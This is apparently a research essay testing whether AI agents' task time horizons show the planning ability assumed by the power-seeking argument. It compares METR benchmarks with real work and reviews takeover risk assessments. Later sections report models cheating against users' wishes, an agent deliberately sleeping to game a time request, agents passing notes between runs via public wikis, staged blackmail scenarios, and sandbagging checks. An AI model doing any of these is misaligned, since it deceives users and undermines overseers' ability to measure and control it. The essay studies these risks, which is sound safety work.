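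Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for the difference from METR's curve. Dropping the shortest tasks from METR's data hardly changed its slope, and errors in the human times could explain the gap only if the typical estimate were off by a factor of 5.5. They think the kind of task matters more, because METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers. The format probably matters too. Each prompt in their study contained all the information needed, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words, without opening files or talking to anyone. Because the models wrote a single answer, they didn't have to complete a series of steps in which an early mistake could spoil later ones. High success on a task that takes a manager 17 hours is therefore weak evidence that a model could carry out a 17-hour plan.

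### Why hour-long horizons left short office tasks undone

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, about an hour, Epoch AI gave three reasons why people still wrote their own emails, even though most emails take much less time than that.

Epoch AI considered the field of work probably the most important factor. People complete about 73 percent of OSWorld's desktop tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. The best AI systems at the time scored a little over 40 percent, although Epoch AI expected them to pass 85 percent by the end of 2025. However, models could find information in texts that would take a person days to read.

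Many jobs also need a success rate far above 50 percent, which greatly shortens the tasks an AI agent can usefully take on, and real tasks are hard to separate from their context. One email in Epoch AI's examples followed up on an earlier conversation about a project, and another was about a possible job. An AI system would not have had information about what the two people had discussed or whether the recipient wanted the job. A model could write either email fluently if it had that information.

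This fits the results of Mertens and colleagues, who supplied the missing information in every prompt and found that most answers were usable. It also suggests that agents often fail at short office tasks because they lack information rather than because they plan poorly. An agent could get the information by asking someone or searching old messages, but it would have to do a little planning to decide what to ask and whom, and neither METR's tasks nor these prompts require that.

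The gap between software tasks and other kinds of work has not closed as time horizons have grown. In November 2026, the best agents could do software tasks that take people about a working week. That month, Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of its employees.

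### Fields that bring power

Of the abilities that Carlsmith lists as bringing power, only some have a measured horizon.

| Ability | Measured horizon | What the tests leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | about 40 hours for software | building physical things |
| Hacking | at the limit of AISI's 12-hour suite, at 80 percent | defenders |
| Research | part of METR's suite (machine learning); 50 to 200 minutes in 2025 on science and mathematics questions | laboratory work and choosing what to study |
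| Business strategy | none | |
| Persuasion | none | |
| Political strategy | none | |
| Military strategy | none | |

Nobody seems to have published a horizon for the last four, and it isn't obvious how anyone could. METR's method needs a fairly stable human time for each task. A salesperson might win over one customer in ten minutes and never win over another, so the time depends on the customer as much as on the task. Strategy against an opponent fits the method even less well, because the difficulty depends on the opponent's skill. Some of this work has been scored, for example by the final balance of an agent that runs a simulated vending business, but there is no clear way to convert that balance into hours.

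A horizon measured in one competitive field can be misleading, as chess shows. Epoch AI relays a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that the AI systems of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days if chess had been the test. The calculation relies on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to human time. Still, chess programs did look many moves ahead, and this did not enable them to plan anything else.

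#### Software ability as the power that matters

The lack of measured time horizons for persuasion and strategy may not matter, because according to Carlsmith, great skill at hacking could be dangerous on its own. Hacking is also the field where agents have most clearly reached the limit of what the available test can measure.

Skill at AI research could matter even more, because a system that is good enough at it could train successors with the abilities it lacks. On this view, METR tests the right things, and the lack of a time horizon for persuasion is a temporary gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports a roughly twofold speedup, which is the main evidence that this process has begun.

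Outsiders can't check much of that assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions. Other tests from METR give less support to the idea that AI could do research alone. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that call for judgment. One task was to design new tests for AI systems, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Research requires good judgment about what is worth doing, and so far models have been worse at this than at coding.

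#### Planning among people as a separate skill

Unlike a program being debugged, people try to work out what the person dealing with them wants, and they may lie, change their minds or join forces with someone else. For example, a plotter who wants a general's support has to predict what the general will do, while the general is guessing what the other generals will do. A general who refuses will still know about the plot. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that METR had no tasks in which an agent goes back and forth with a person, so a long time horizon on its suite is not direct evidence that an agent can handle such situations.

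A chess program can only play chess, however, whereas a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text that people wrote about one another, and the same model can write both code and a sales pitch. The ratings for sales and management answers suggest that models can describe a sensible plan in those fields, but a good 700-word answer doesn't show whether they could carry one out while other people push back. METR's comparison of fields also gives some reason to expect that progress outside software will be delayed, not permanently blocked, because task lengths for computer use were about two years behind and growing at a similar rate. That is a single example, though, and its main difficulty was clicking in the right place, not dealing with people.

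This dispute matters more for some premises of the power-seeking argument than for others. Premise one requires systems that can plan in some fields that bring power, and the evidence from software and hacking supports it whether or not planning among people is a separate skill. Premise five requires nearly all of humanity to lose its power permanently, although billions of people would be trying to prevent it. If dealing with people is a separate skill, software horizons provide little evidence about that premise, unless AI systems become good enough at research to build successors that have the skill. That research would require the kind of judgment on which AI systems were weakest in METR's November tests.

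## Well-specified test tasks compared with messy real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program to check the result. Most paid work, even in software, is messier, with unclear goals, hidden context or other people involved. Agents that do well on tidy tasks may do much worse on messy ones, and carrying out a plan to gain power would be very messy.

### How messy METR's own tasks are

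For its first time horizon paper, METR scored its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 messiness factors, such as whether the task is novel, whether resources are limited and whether the environment changes while the agent works. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length. METR staff who read failed runs similarly found that agents struggled when they got no clear feedback on their progress and when they had to look for information that nobody had pointed them to.

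Models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones, and METR found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks alone. This suggests that messiness lowers performance by a roughly constant amount, so horizons on messy tasks would be shorter but would double just as often.

The evidence covers only a narrow range of messiness. METR's tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. So the comparison is between very clean tasks and fairly clean ones, and a program graded the work on both.

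METR also fitted horizons to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems that people reported and fixed in large open-source programs such as Django and Matplotlib. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. METR suspects that some of the difference comes from how annotators estimated the human times. They judged how long a task would take an engineer who knows the program, which may understate what an outsider needs, especially on easier tasks. That would make the early models' horizons too short and the growth look too fast. Still, the trend was not slower on real code. But SWE-bench Verified includes only problems with clear descriptions and automatic tests, so it leaves out much of the mess in real software work.

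### Code that passes the tests

Automatic scoring runs a program, such as a set of tests, on the agent's work, while in holistic scoring a person judges whether the work is usable. In August 2025, METR compared the two methods by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average.

The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38 percent of the time. But when METR staff reviewed its work as a submission to the project, none of the work they reviewed could have been accepted as it was. The main feature often worked, but the agent had written too few tests, left out documentation, or produced code that was badly formatted or hard to maintain. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix an attempt that had passed the tests, a third of the average time a task took from scratch. METR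 still cites this study when it warns that agents' performance "drops substantially" under holistic scoring.

The study was small and used one model, which is now old. METR ran a larger one in March 2026, using SWE-bench Verified. Four people who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 code changes by AI agents. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

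METR also had the maintainers review changes that human developers had written and the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68 percent. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68 percent, so a model with a 34 percent approval rate would score 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower than on the automatic tests. Their scores also rose more slowly, by roughly 10 points less per year, though METR considers that result only suggestive.

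The agents had one attempt at each change. A human contributor whose change is rejected reads the reviewer's comments and tries again, and an agent could do the same. The study therefore shows how much automatic tests overstate the quality of a first attempt, but it does not measure how much agents would gain from a round of comments.

A simple model shows how much unusable work affects a time horizon. Suppose an agent passes the tests on a task that takes a human time t with probability p(t), as in METR's success curve, and a reviewer accepts a fixed share c of the work that passes. The chance of usable work is then c × p(t). The table shows the result for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours on automatic tests and a success curve as steep as GPT-5's.

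| Share of passing work that is usable | 50% horizon for usable work | 80% horizon for usable work |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 7.6 hours | 46 minutes |
| 70% | 3.2 hours | none |
| 60% | 1.4 hours | none |
| 50% | none | none |

If reviewers accept half of the solutions that pass the tests, as in the maintainer study, the agent has no 50% horizon for usable work, because it would need to pass the tests every time. If they accept 70%, the horizon for usable work is about a third of the horizon on automatic tests. Both horizons grow equally fast as long as the acceptance rate stays the same. But the rate probably falls as tasks get longer, since a bigger piece of work gives a reviewer more to object to, and the gap would then widen as horizons grow.

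### Developers working with AI

Another way to test agents on real work is to see whether they save people time. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

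The developers expected AI to reduce the time they spent by 24 percent, and afterward they believed it had reduced it by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's suite, so many readers were surprised that it didn't help with tasks that took a couple of hours. But the developers knew their projects well and held their code to high standards, and METR's suite doesn't test for either of these.

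That result may now be out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) presents new data suggesting that more recent models speed developers up. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took about 4 percent less, though the confidence intervals for both estimates included zero.

The true speedup was probably larger, because some developers refused to join, or kept tasks out of the study, when they expected AI to help a lot and didn't want to risk doing the work by hand. That left METR with the tasks where AI helps least. Many developers also now run several agents at once, so the time they spend on any single task is hard to define. METR considers the trial's method unreliable for these reasons and is looking for alternatives.

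The trial measured people using AI, so it is indirect evidence of what agents can do alone. It is better evidence about self-reports, because the developers' estimates of AI's effect were off by 39 percentage points and got its direction wrong. Surveys of how useful AI is at work therefore deserve some suspicion.

### Tasks that call for judgment

Designing new tests for AI systems, one of the tasks in METR's November 2026 update, measures foresight better than most coding tasks do. A good test has to work even when the agent taking it looks for loopholes, so the designer has to predict what that agent will try.

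METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, yet Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if the bar is lower than the standard for a test METR would use, for example if it marks a design that a reviewer would take seriously.

The philosophical arguments that models graded less well than people did probably came from the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, which METR (2026) also used in its September test of Opus 5.5. Grading arguments only requires a model to recognize good ones, not to act, so a poor result doesn't show that the model would plan badly. But choosing among research directions also depends on recognizing good reasons.

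Earlier METR tests of unreleased Claude models support the same conclusion. When METR gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June 2026, the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. A scientist who does that can carry out every later step well and still produce a useless result. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on a task called Sunlight, in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report on it.

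The contrast with gradable work is clearest for Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because it did well on a budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set quality in the least time. An agent can check its progress on this task by running its code and timing it. Yet METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. METR drafted its summaries of the Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tests, and Anthropic could review and edit them before METR signed off.

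None of these results is a time horizon, and a doubling time can't be calculated from two grades such as "borderline above the bar." Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. It also reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was unsurprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

### Unaided work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to measuring a horizon for real work. The company estimated how often its researchers' coding agents complete a task without human intervention, and grouped the tasks by how much effort they would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two groups.

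| Estimated human effort | Completed unaided in March 2026 | Completed unaided in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures give a rough time horizon if every task is assumed to take the geometric midpoint of its group, about 2.8 hours for the first group and 5.7 hours for the second. For October, the odds of success are 0.85 for the shorter tasks and 0.54 for the longer ones, a fall of 37 percent when human time doubles. Fitting METR's success curve through these two points gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes and 13 minutes.

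The 80% horizons are much less certain than the 50% horizons, because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the data. Rounding alone could put the October 80% horizon anywhere from 13 to 20 minutes, if the percentages were off by half a point in opposite directions.

OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the increase doesn't measure the change in capability alone. The success rate would rise if researchers learned what agents are good at and gave them more suitable tasks, and fall if they came to trust agents with harder and vaguer ones.

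Success varied even more with the kind of work than with its length. Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Someone who monitors a training run repeats the same checks and has to notice when a number looks wrong. Serving code has to work with a large existing system, and a mistake may only appear under heavy use. Monitoring could take a person hours without requiring much planning.

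An agent that fails half the time can still be very valuable if a person supervises it. In response to a hypothetical survey question, OpenAI's median researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power, or 40 percent of its staff, to keep the agents. METR's trial is a reason to be wary of such answers, but the researchers also use the agents heavily: the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI per day in October, at list prices. Even so, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". The researchers choose the tasks, notice the failures and decide what to do next, so they do most of the long-range planning.

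### Testing Naam's comparison

Naam finds that the 80% horizon on benchmarks is 33 times as long as on real work for the models OpenAI used, and 41 times as long for those Google used. If the benchmark horizon is instead that of the best model available on September 1, which is 26.7 hours in Naam's reconstruction, the ratios are 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google.

Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives real-work horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The rough calculation from OpenAI's two groups of tasks gave 16 minutes. So Naam's real-work figure for OpenAI is reasonable, at least as a reading of the company's own numbers.

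The benchmark estimate looks too high, since the best agents' 80% horizon on METR's tasks was probably about 4 to 10 hours in November. That is 15 to 50 times as long as 12 to 16 minutes, so the ratio of 133 is probably an overestimate, but 33 is well within the plausible range. At a 50% success rate, where both estimates are more reliable, the ratio is about 18 (40 hours to 2.2 hours).

A gap that large needs an explanation, and there are several candidates.

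The two measures may define human time differently. METR times people who are new to the task. If OpenAI estimates the time its own researchers would take, the same task would be much shorter on OpenAI's scale, because those researchers know the company's code. METR found that newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that held for all of OpenAI's tasks, it would reduce an 18-fold gap to at most about 3.6-fold, and possibly eliminate it. It probably doesn't hold for all of them, since some must need little knowledge of the company's code, but familiarity with the code could still be the largest single cause of the gap.

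OpenAI also defines success differently. A program grades METR's runs, whereas OpenAI counts a task as a success only if the agent finished it without human intervention. A one-line correction from a researcher, or a change in what the researcher wants, may turn a nearly finished task into a failure. If work at OpenAI can pass a test without being usable, as the open-source maintainers found with theirs, that alone could make the horizon several times shorter.

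OpenAI's figures also allow an estimate of the effect of impossible tasks. If a fifth of the tasks in each group were impossible, agents completed 57.5% of the possible tasks in the shorter group and about 44% in the longer one. Refitting the curve then gives an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes instead of 16, and a 50% horizon of about four hours instead of 2.2. This would cut the gap by a factor of two or three but leave most of it.

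These explanations can overlap, so multiplying them would overstate their combined effect, but they could plausibly account for most of the gap even if METR's measurements are correct. METR's horizon is the length of well-specified, self-contained work that an agent can do as well as a person new to it, while OpenAI's is the length of work that an insider can hand over without having to think about it again.

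Naam concludes that the charts based on METR's data are wrong about what AI can do now and about how fast it will improve. The claim about current ability is too strong as a criticism of METR, which warns that its horizons don't measure an experienced employee's work. But METR has not always been this careful. In a note on the measure's limitations, it calls the horizon the amount of serial human labor that AI can replace at a 50 percent success rate. Readers could easily take "replace" to cover the labor of the people they work with.

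The criticism applies better to forecasts that treat the benchmark horizon as the length of research project that AI can do alone. A forecaster who expects AI to take over research when the horizon reaches a month or a year has to say which horizon they mean. An 18-fold gap is about 4.2 doublings, so if the gap stayed constant and the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the forecast would be only about 15 months early.

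### Whether the horizon on messy work is growing exponentially

OpenAI's data suggest that the gap is growing, as Naam says. By the rough calculation, OpenAI's 50% horizon on real work grew from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months (four to six, allowing for rounding). The reported doubling time for METR's tasks is shorter, at 3.6 months. If both rates continued, the ratio between the two horizons would double about every 13 months.

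At an 80 percent success rate, the real-work horizon grew only from 13 minutes to 16, a difference that rounding error could explain and that fits the slow growth Naam found. The success curve became flatter because agents improved more on the 4-to-8-hour tasks than on the 2-to-4-hour ones. METR's data showed the same flattening. On real work, a flat curve may mean that a steady share of requests fails for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing password or a misunderstood instruction.

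Two months of data can't show whether the growth is exponential, since two points fit an exponential curve, a straight line and many other shapes. The best evidence for exponential growth on messier tasks is still METR's 2025 comparison, which covered a longer period but much cleaner work. The maintainer study gives weak evidence that usable work improves more slowly than work that passes tests. OpenAI's figures give fairly good evidence that agents got much better at real tasks in 2026, with the odds of success roughly tripling in both groups, but they can't show how long that improvement will last.

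Agents may keep performing worse on messy real work than on well-specified test tasks, because reinforcement learning suits tasks whose success is quick to confirm. But companies now have records of hundreds of thousands of real tasks that their staff assigned to agents, including which ones a person had to rescue. If companies trained agents on those records, the agents would begin to improve on some of the messy tasks too.

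### Why messiness matters for planning

Messy work allows much less trial and error than tasks with software tests. Suppose an agent has a 20 percent chance of choosing the right approach. If it can check each attempt with a test, and the attempts are independent, it has an 89 percent chance of succeeding within ten attempts. If it learns the result only after three months, it gets one attempt, with a 20 percent chance of success. The agent can make up the difference only by predicting which approach will work, which is what it means to plan using a model of the world.

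Plans to gain power would mostly resemble messy real work. An attempt to win an official's trust, buy a company or hide a copy of oneself on someone else's servers gives little feedback until it has succeeded or failed. Agents' weakness on tasks with unclear feedback and hard-to-find information is therefore more relevant to the later premises of the power-seeking argument than their strength on METR's suite.

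Some of the difficulty of messy real work comes from having to guess what someone else wants. When a maintainer rejects code that passes every test, the agent has usually failed to do this, and a vague request from an employee poses the same problem. A system pursuing its own aims wouldn't have to guess what someone else meant by them. It would still face hidden context, other people and late feedback, and it would have to predict what people would accept whenever it needed their cooperation. So results on real work probably understate how well agents could pursue a goal they already had, but nobody has measured by how much.

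Researchers could test which kinds of messiness matter most by giving agents the same long task in several versions: one with a vague goal, one with a hidden fact that the agent has to ask for, one with a colleague who has other priorities, and one in which test results arrive only at the end. If success fell most in the version with the vague goal, the gap between benchmarks and real work would reflect agents' failure to understand what people want. If it fell most in the version with delayed results, the long horizons on METR's suite would depend heavily on quick feedback, making them poor evidence of the planning that the power-seeking argument describes.

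## From completing assigned tasks to planning toward an objective

Even an agent that handled messy work as well as tidy work would be doing work that someone else chose. In METR's tests, a person writes the instructions, chooses the agent's files and tools, limits its time or tokens, and writes the program that scores the result. The agent starts each run with no memory of earlier ones. But the power-seeking argument concerns systems whose own objectives lead them to do things nobody intended. The last step of the inference is therefore from an agent pursuing a goal during a test to it having objectives that matter outside the test.

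### What a horizon test exercises

An agent makes many choices within a run. In METR's data conversion task, for example, it must decide for itself which rule to try first and when to give that rule up. A horizon test therefore exercises an agent's ability to form, carry out and revise plans, but only plans that serve the assigned goal and fit within the run.

| Part of planning | Who or what supplies it in a horizon test |
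|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | METR |
| Choosing steps toward the goal | the agent |
| Revising the steps after a setback | the agent |
| Deciding when to stop | the agent, within METR's limits |
| Keeping an objective from one task to the next | nothing, because every run starts fresh |
| Gaining resources for use after the task | nothing, because the score ignores it |
| Acting on a picture of its own situation | the agent might do this, but few tasks call for it |

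The bottom three rows matter most for the later premises, and a longer task wouldn't add much to any of them. An agent that spent a month rebuilding a large program would revise its plans far more often than one that spent an hour converting data, but its goal would still come from the instructions and stop applying when the run ended.

### Whether an assigned objective is enough

Carlsmith's condition requires plans in pursuit of objectives but doesn't restrict where the objectives come from. A contractor renovating a kitchen plans the job as thoroughly as the owner would, even though the contractor stops caring about the kitchen once the job is over. If the contractor counts as a planner, then an agent with a long time horizon on assigned tasks already satisfies the condition, provided that it completed those tasks by planning.

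An assigned objective can also lead to unintended behavior. An agent told to make a program run faster has some reason to get more computing power, no matter who chose the goal. METR saw a mild version of this in its own tests. In its 2025 work on models' written reasoning, it found that some models cheated to get the result users had asked for, even though they knew the users wouldn't want them to.

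People can also give agents objectives that are as broad and long-lasting as they like, such as increasing a company's profits over the next ten years. If an agent can plan, giving it a dangerous objective might take only a sentence of instructions. The ability to plan is therefore the limiting factor, and task horizons are relevant because they are evidence about that ability.

The opposing view begins with premises three and four. These premises require the system to have objectives that extend beyond one task, persist through interruptions and other instructions, and matter enough to the system that it would act against people to achieve them. Task-length horizons do not measure any of these properties.

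Suppose two agents do equally good work on every task METR gives them. One cares only about finishing the task at hand, while the other has a goal years away and does good work so that people will deploy it. The two agents have the same time horizon, and longer tasks wouldn't distinguish them, because METR scores their work and not their reasons for doing it.

Comparing people supports the same conclusion. Most competent professionals can finish a month-long project, but very few try to take over a company, let alone a country. Those who do seem to differ from the rest in ambition, initiative and persistence after rejection, and hardly at all in the length of the tasks they can complete. If task length is such a poor predictor of which people pursue large goals of their own, it may also be a poor predictor of which AI systems would.

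This comparison is weaker than it looks, because different things may limit people and AI systems. Differences in working memory explain a lot of the variation in human reasoning, but they would explain little among beings who all had enormous memories. Conversely, task length may matter a great deal among AI agents, which couldn't stick with a job for an hour until 2025, but hardly at all among people, nearly all of whom can stick with one for a month.

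The view that an assigned objective is enough seems right about premise one, which only requires that people can build planners, but it is weaker on premise four. An agent told to raise profits for ten years may lose that goal once the instruction is far back in its record and other demands have piled up. Thorstad's question about motivation is whether an agent that kept the goal would break the law or resist its owners to achieve it. Long horizons make it more likely that an agent could pursue such a goal competently, but they don't show whether it would, or how far it would go.

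### Attempts to measure goal-directedness directly

A model can fail at a task because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use an ability it has, and a time horizon counts both as failures. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate them. They test what a model can do on small subtasks in a simulated world of blocks, and use the results to predict how well it would do on a larger task if it used all of those abilities. Goal-directedness is then

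(actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)

A model that does no better than chance gets 0, and a model that makes full use of its abilities gets 1. For example, if acting at random would score 30, the model's subtask results predict a score of 80, and the model scores 60, its goal-directedness is (60 − 30)/(80 − 30), or 0.6.

Most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed by this standard. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks that required gathering information, mental effort or carrying out a plan, and it differed from the model's task performance. Motivational prompts had only a moderate effect. This suggests that goal-directedness is distinct from ability, and that a horizon test measures the two together. But the researchers chose the goals here too, so a score of 1 would mean only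 that a model fully uses its abilities on whatever it is told to do.

Later work tests whether agents keep working on a task for as long as a person asks. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks and added an instruction to work for a full stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. They point out that METR's horizons don't measure whether an agent is aware of its running time or can control it.

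| Agent | Runs that ended within 5 percent of the requested time | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, regardless of how long it was asked to work. The request affected it much more on open-ended tasks, where there is always something left to improve. Astra stayed close to the requested time, but in 14 of 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish and then deliberately slept. This met the wording of the request but not its purpose. An agent trying to produce the best possible result would have spent that time checking or improving its work, if there was anything left to improve.

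These results are consistent with agents that pursue the task as they understand it and then stop, which is somewhat reassuring. They also show that models that can complete long tasks can behave very differently. Fable and Astra are both among the strongest public models, but one ignores a time limit that the other follows almost to the minute.

The evidence that agents act on information about their own situation is more worrying. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation by Von Arx and colleagues into agents believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs. The agents used an external "heartbeat", a signal repeated at intervals, to find out when their runs would end, and public wikis to pass information between runs. Sharing notes this way is a step toward persistence, which a horizon test rules out by starting every run fresh. This behavior doesn't necessarily mean that the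 agents had an objective of their own, since knowing when a run will end and what earlier runs learned would help with almost any assigned task. But if the agents did this unprompted, they chose a subgoal that extends beyond a single run.

Evaluators also test models in staged conflicts. In one, an AI system told to promote American interests learns that an executive is about to replace it with a system that doesn't share that goal. The executive is then trapped in a life-threatening situation, and the AI system can cancel the emergency call. METR ran this scenario, and others that tempt the model to blackmail someone or leak information, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. The model never took the harmful action in ten runs of each scenario, although it considered doing so in its reasoning in the emergency scenario.

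If a model takes no harmful action in thirty runs, its rate of harmful action could still be as high as about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For the ten runs of a single scenario, the upper limit is about 26 percent. Models also often recognize tests, so good behavior in a staged conflict is weaker evidence than it appears. The goal in the emergency scenario was again assigned, so the scenario tests how far a model will go for a goal it has been given. To find out whether a model has a goal of its own, researchers would need to look for the same preference across many unrelated tasks.

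### The horizon as a ceiling

METR has used time horizons in its risk judgments mainly to argue that models can't yet do certain dangerous things. In August 2025 it judged that modest further development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through either the automation of AI research or rogue replication, both of which it treats as precursors of an AI takeover. In the first scenario, AI speeds up researchers more than tenfold or otherwise sets off a rapid intelligence explosion. In the second, AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of people, and evade shutdown.

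A "modest" improvement meant one no larger than the improvement from o3 to GPT-5. METR later called it circular to define a forecast by the size of the resulting improvement, and switched to forecasting over a fixed period.

METR explained this reasoning in full three months later, when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured a 50% horizon of two hours and 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. It then projected the horizon six months ahead, using many plausible combinations of growth rate and starting point and assuming that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the results was 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR judged that most reasonable ways of projecting the horizon would give less than 20 hours.

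METR compared the 20-hour horizon with what each scenario requires. A tenfold speedup is impossible if people spend more than a tenth of the original time reviewing and correcting what AI produces. Staying under that limit would take nearly full automation of engineering with very little oversight, and METR didn't expect that from agents that would still fail half the time at 20-hour tasks. Rogue replication would require agents to carry out complicated operations reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop them. METR also expected agents to do worse in the real world than on its task suite, so it treated the horizon as a generous estimate.

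METR did not name a horizon that would be long enough for either scenario. It said only that 20 hours fell short.

This use of the horizon is sounder than using it as proof of planning. For an AI system to cause a catastrophe on its own initiative, it has to be able to, it has to be disposed to, and the safeguards have to fail. The chance of all three can't exceed the chance of the first. If there is a 1 percent chance that a model has the ability, the risk is at most 1 percent, even if nobody knows anything about its objectives. If the chance is 90 percent, the risk could be anything up to 90 percent, so the bound is almost uninformative. A short horizon can therefore be enough to show that the risk is low, but when the horizon is long, the assessment has to rely on evidence about objectives and safeguards.

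Even the measured ceiling on a model's ability depends partly on its objectives, because a model could deliberately do badly on a test. METR looked for signs of this in 81 records of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's runs that included its reasoning, and found none. Its automatic monitor had earlier caught 79 percent of artificial examples. METR also relied on unverified statements from OpenAI that training hadn't suppressed the relevant abilities or given the model a direct incentive to hide misaligned reasoning. Another of METR's arguments was that the model was too unreliable to carry out sophisticated sabotage. That argument is partly circular, because it relies on the same low measurement that the model might have faked, but METR also pointed to other benchmarks and to the gains OpenAI expected from the amount of training.

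The projection covered only OpenAI's models. Over the same six months, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours and an early Claude Mythos Preview passed 16. Anthropic's models therefore improved at roughly the pace METR had set as an aggressive upper limit for OpenAI's. In November 2026, the best agents were at about 40 hours, twice the length METR had called insufficient.

### Risk judgments without a short horizon

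In late 2025, METR (2025) announced that it would assess whole companies instead of single models, using real-world impacts, extrapolation and information from the companies in addition to its own tests. The reviews that followed show that judging a company is much harder than judging a single model.

In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected the evidence. Anthropic had relied on a small, coarse staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it fully. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It was persuaded by its own evaluation results, which it still used to put an upper limit on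 the model's abilities, and by the fact that nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field.

A month later METR summarized its first *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given it access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the "ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge. Task length is evidence about ability, but establishing motive requires other evidence, such as records of agents cheating or deceiving.

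Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes the same separation. It claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and, separately, that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. It also lists ways this case could fail, including that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models grow.

In October 2026, METR published its review of that part of the case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They judged Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would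 detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. So in October the argument still depended on the models' limited abilities, but METR's published suite could no longer measure how limited they were.

By November METR was measuring the feared speedup of AI research directly, with a much deeper investigation of how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. Based on this investigation, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the investigation, reviewing internal performance data, computing budgets,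 staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

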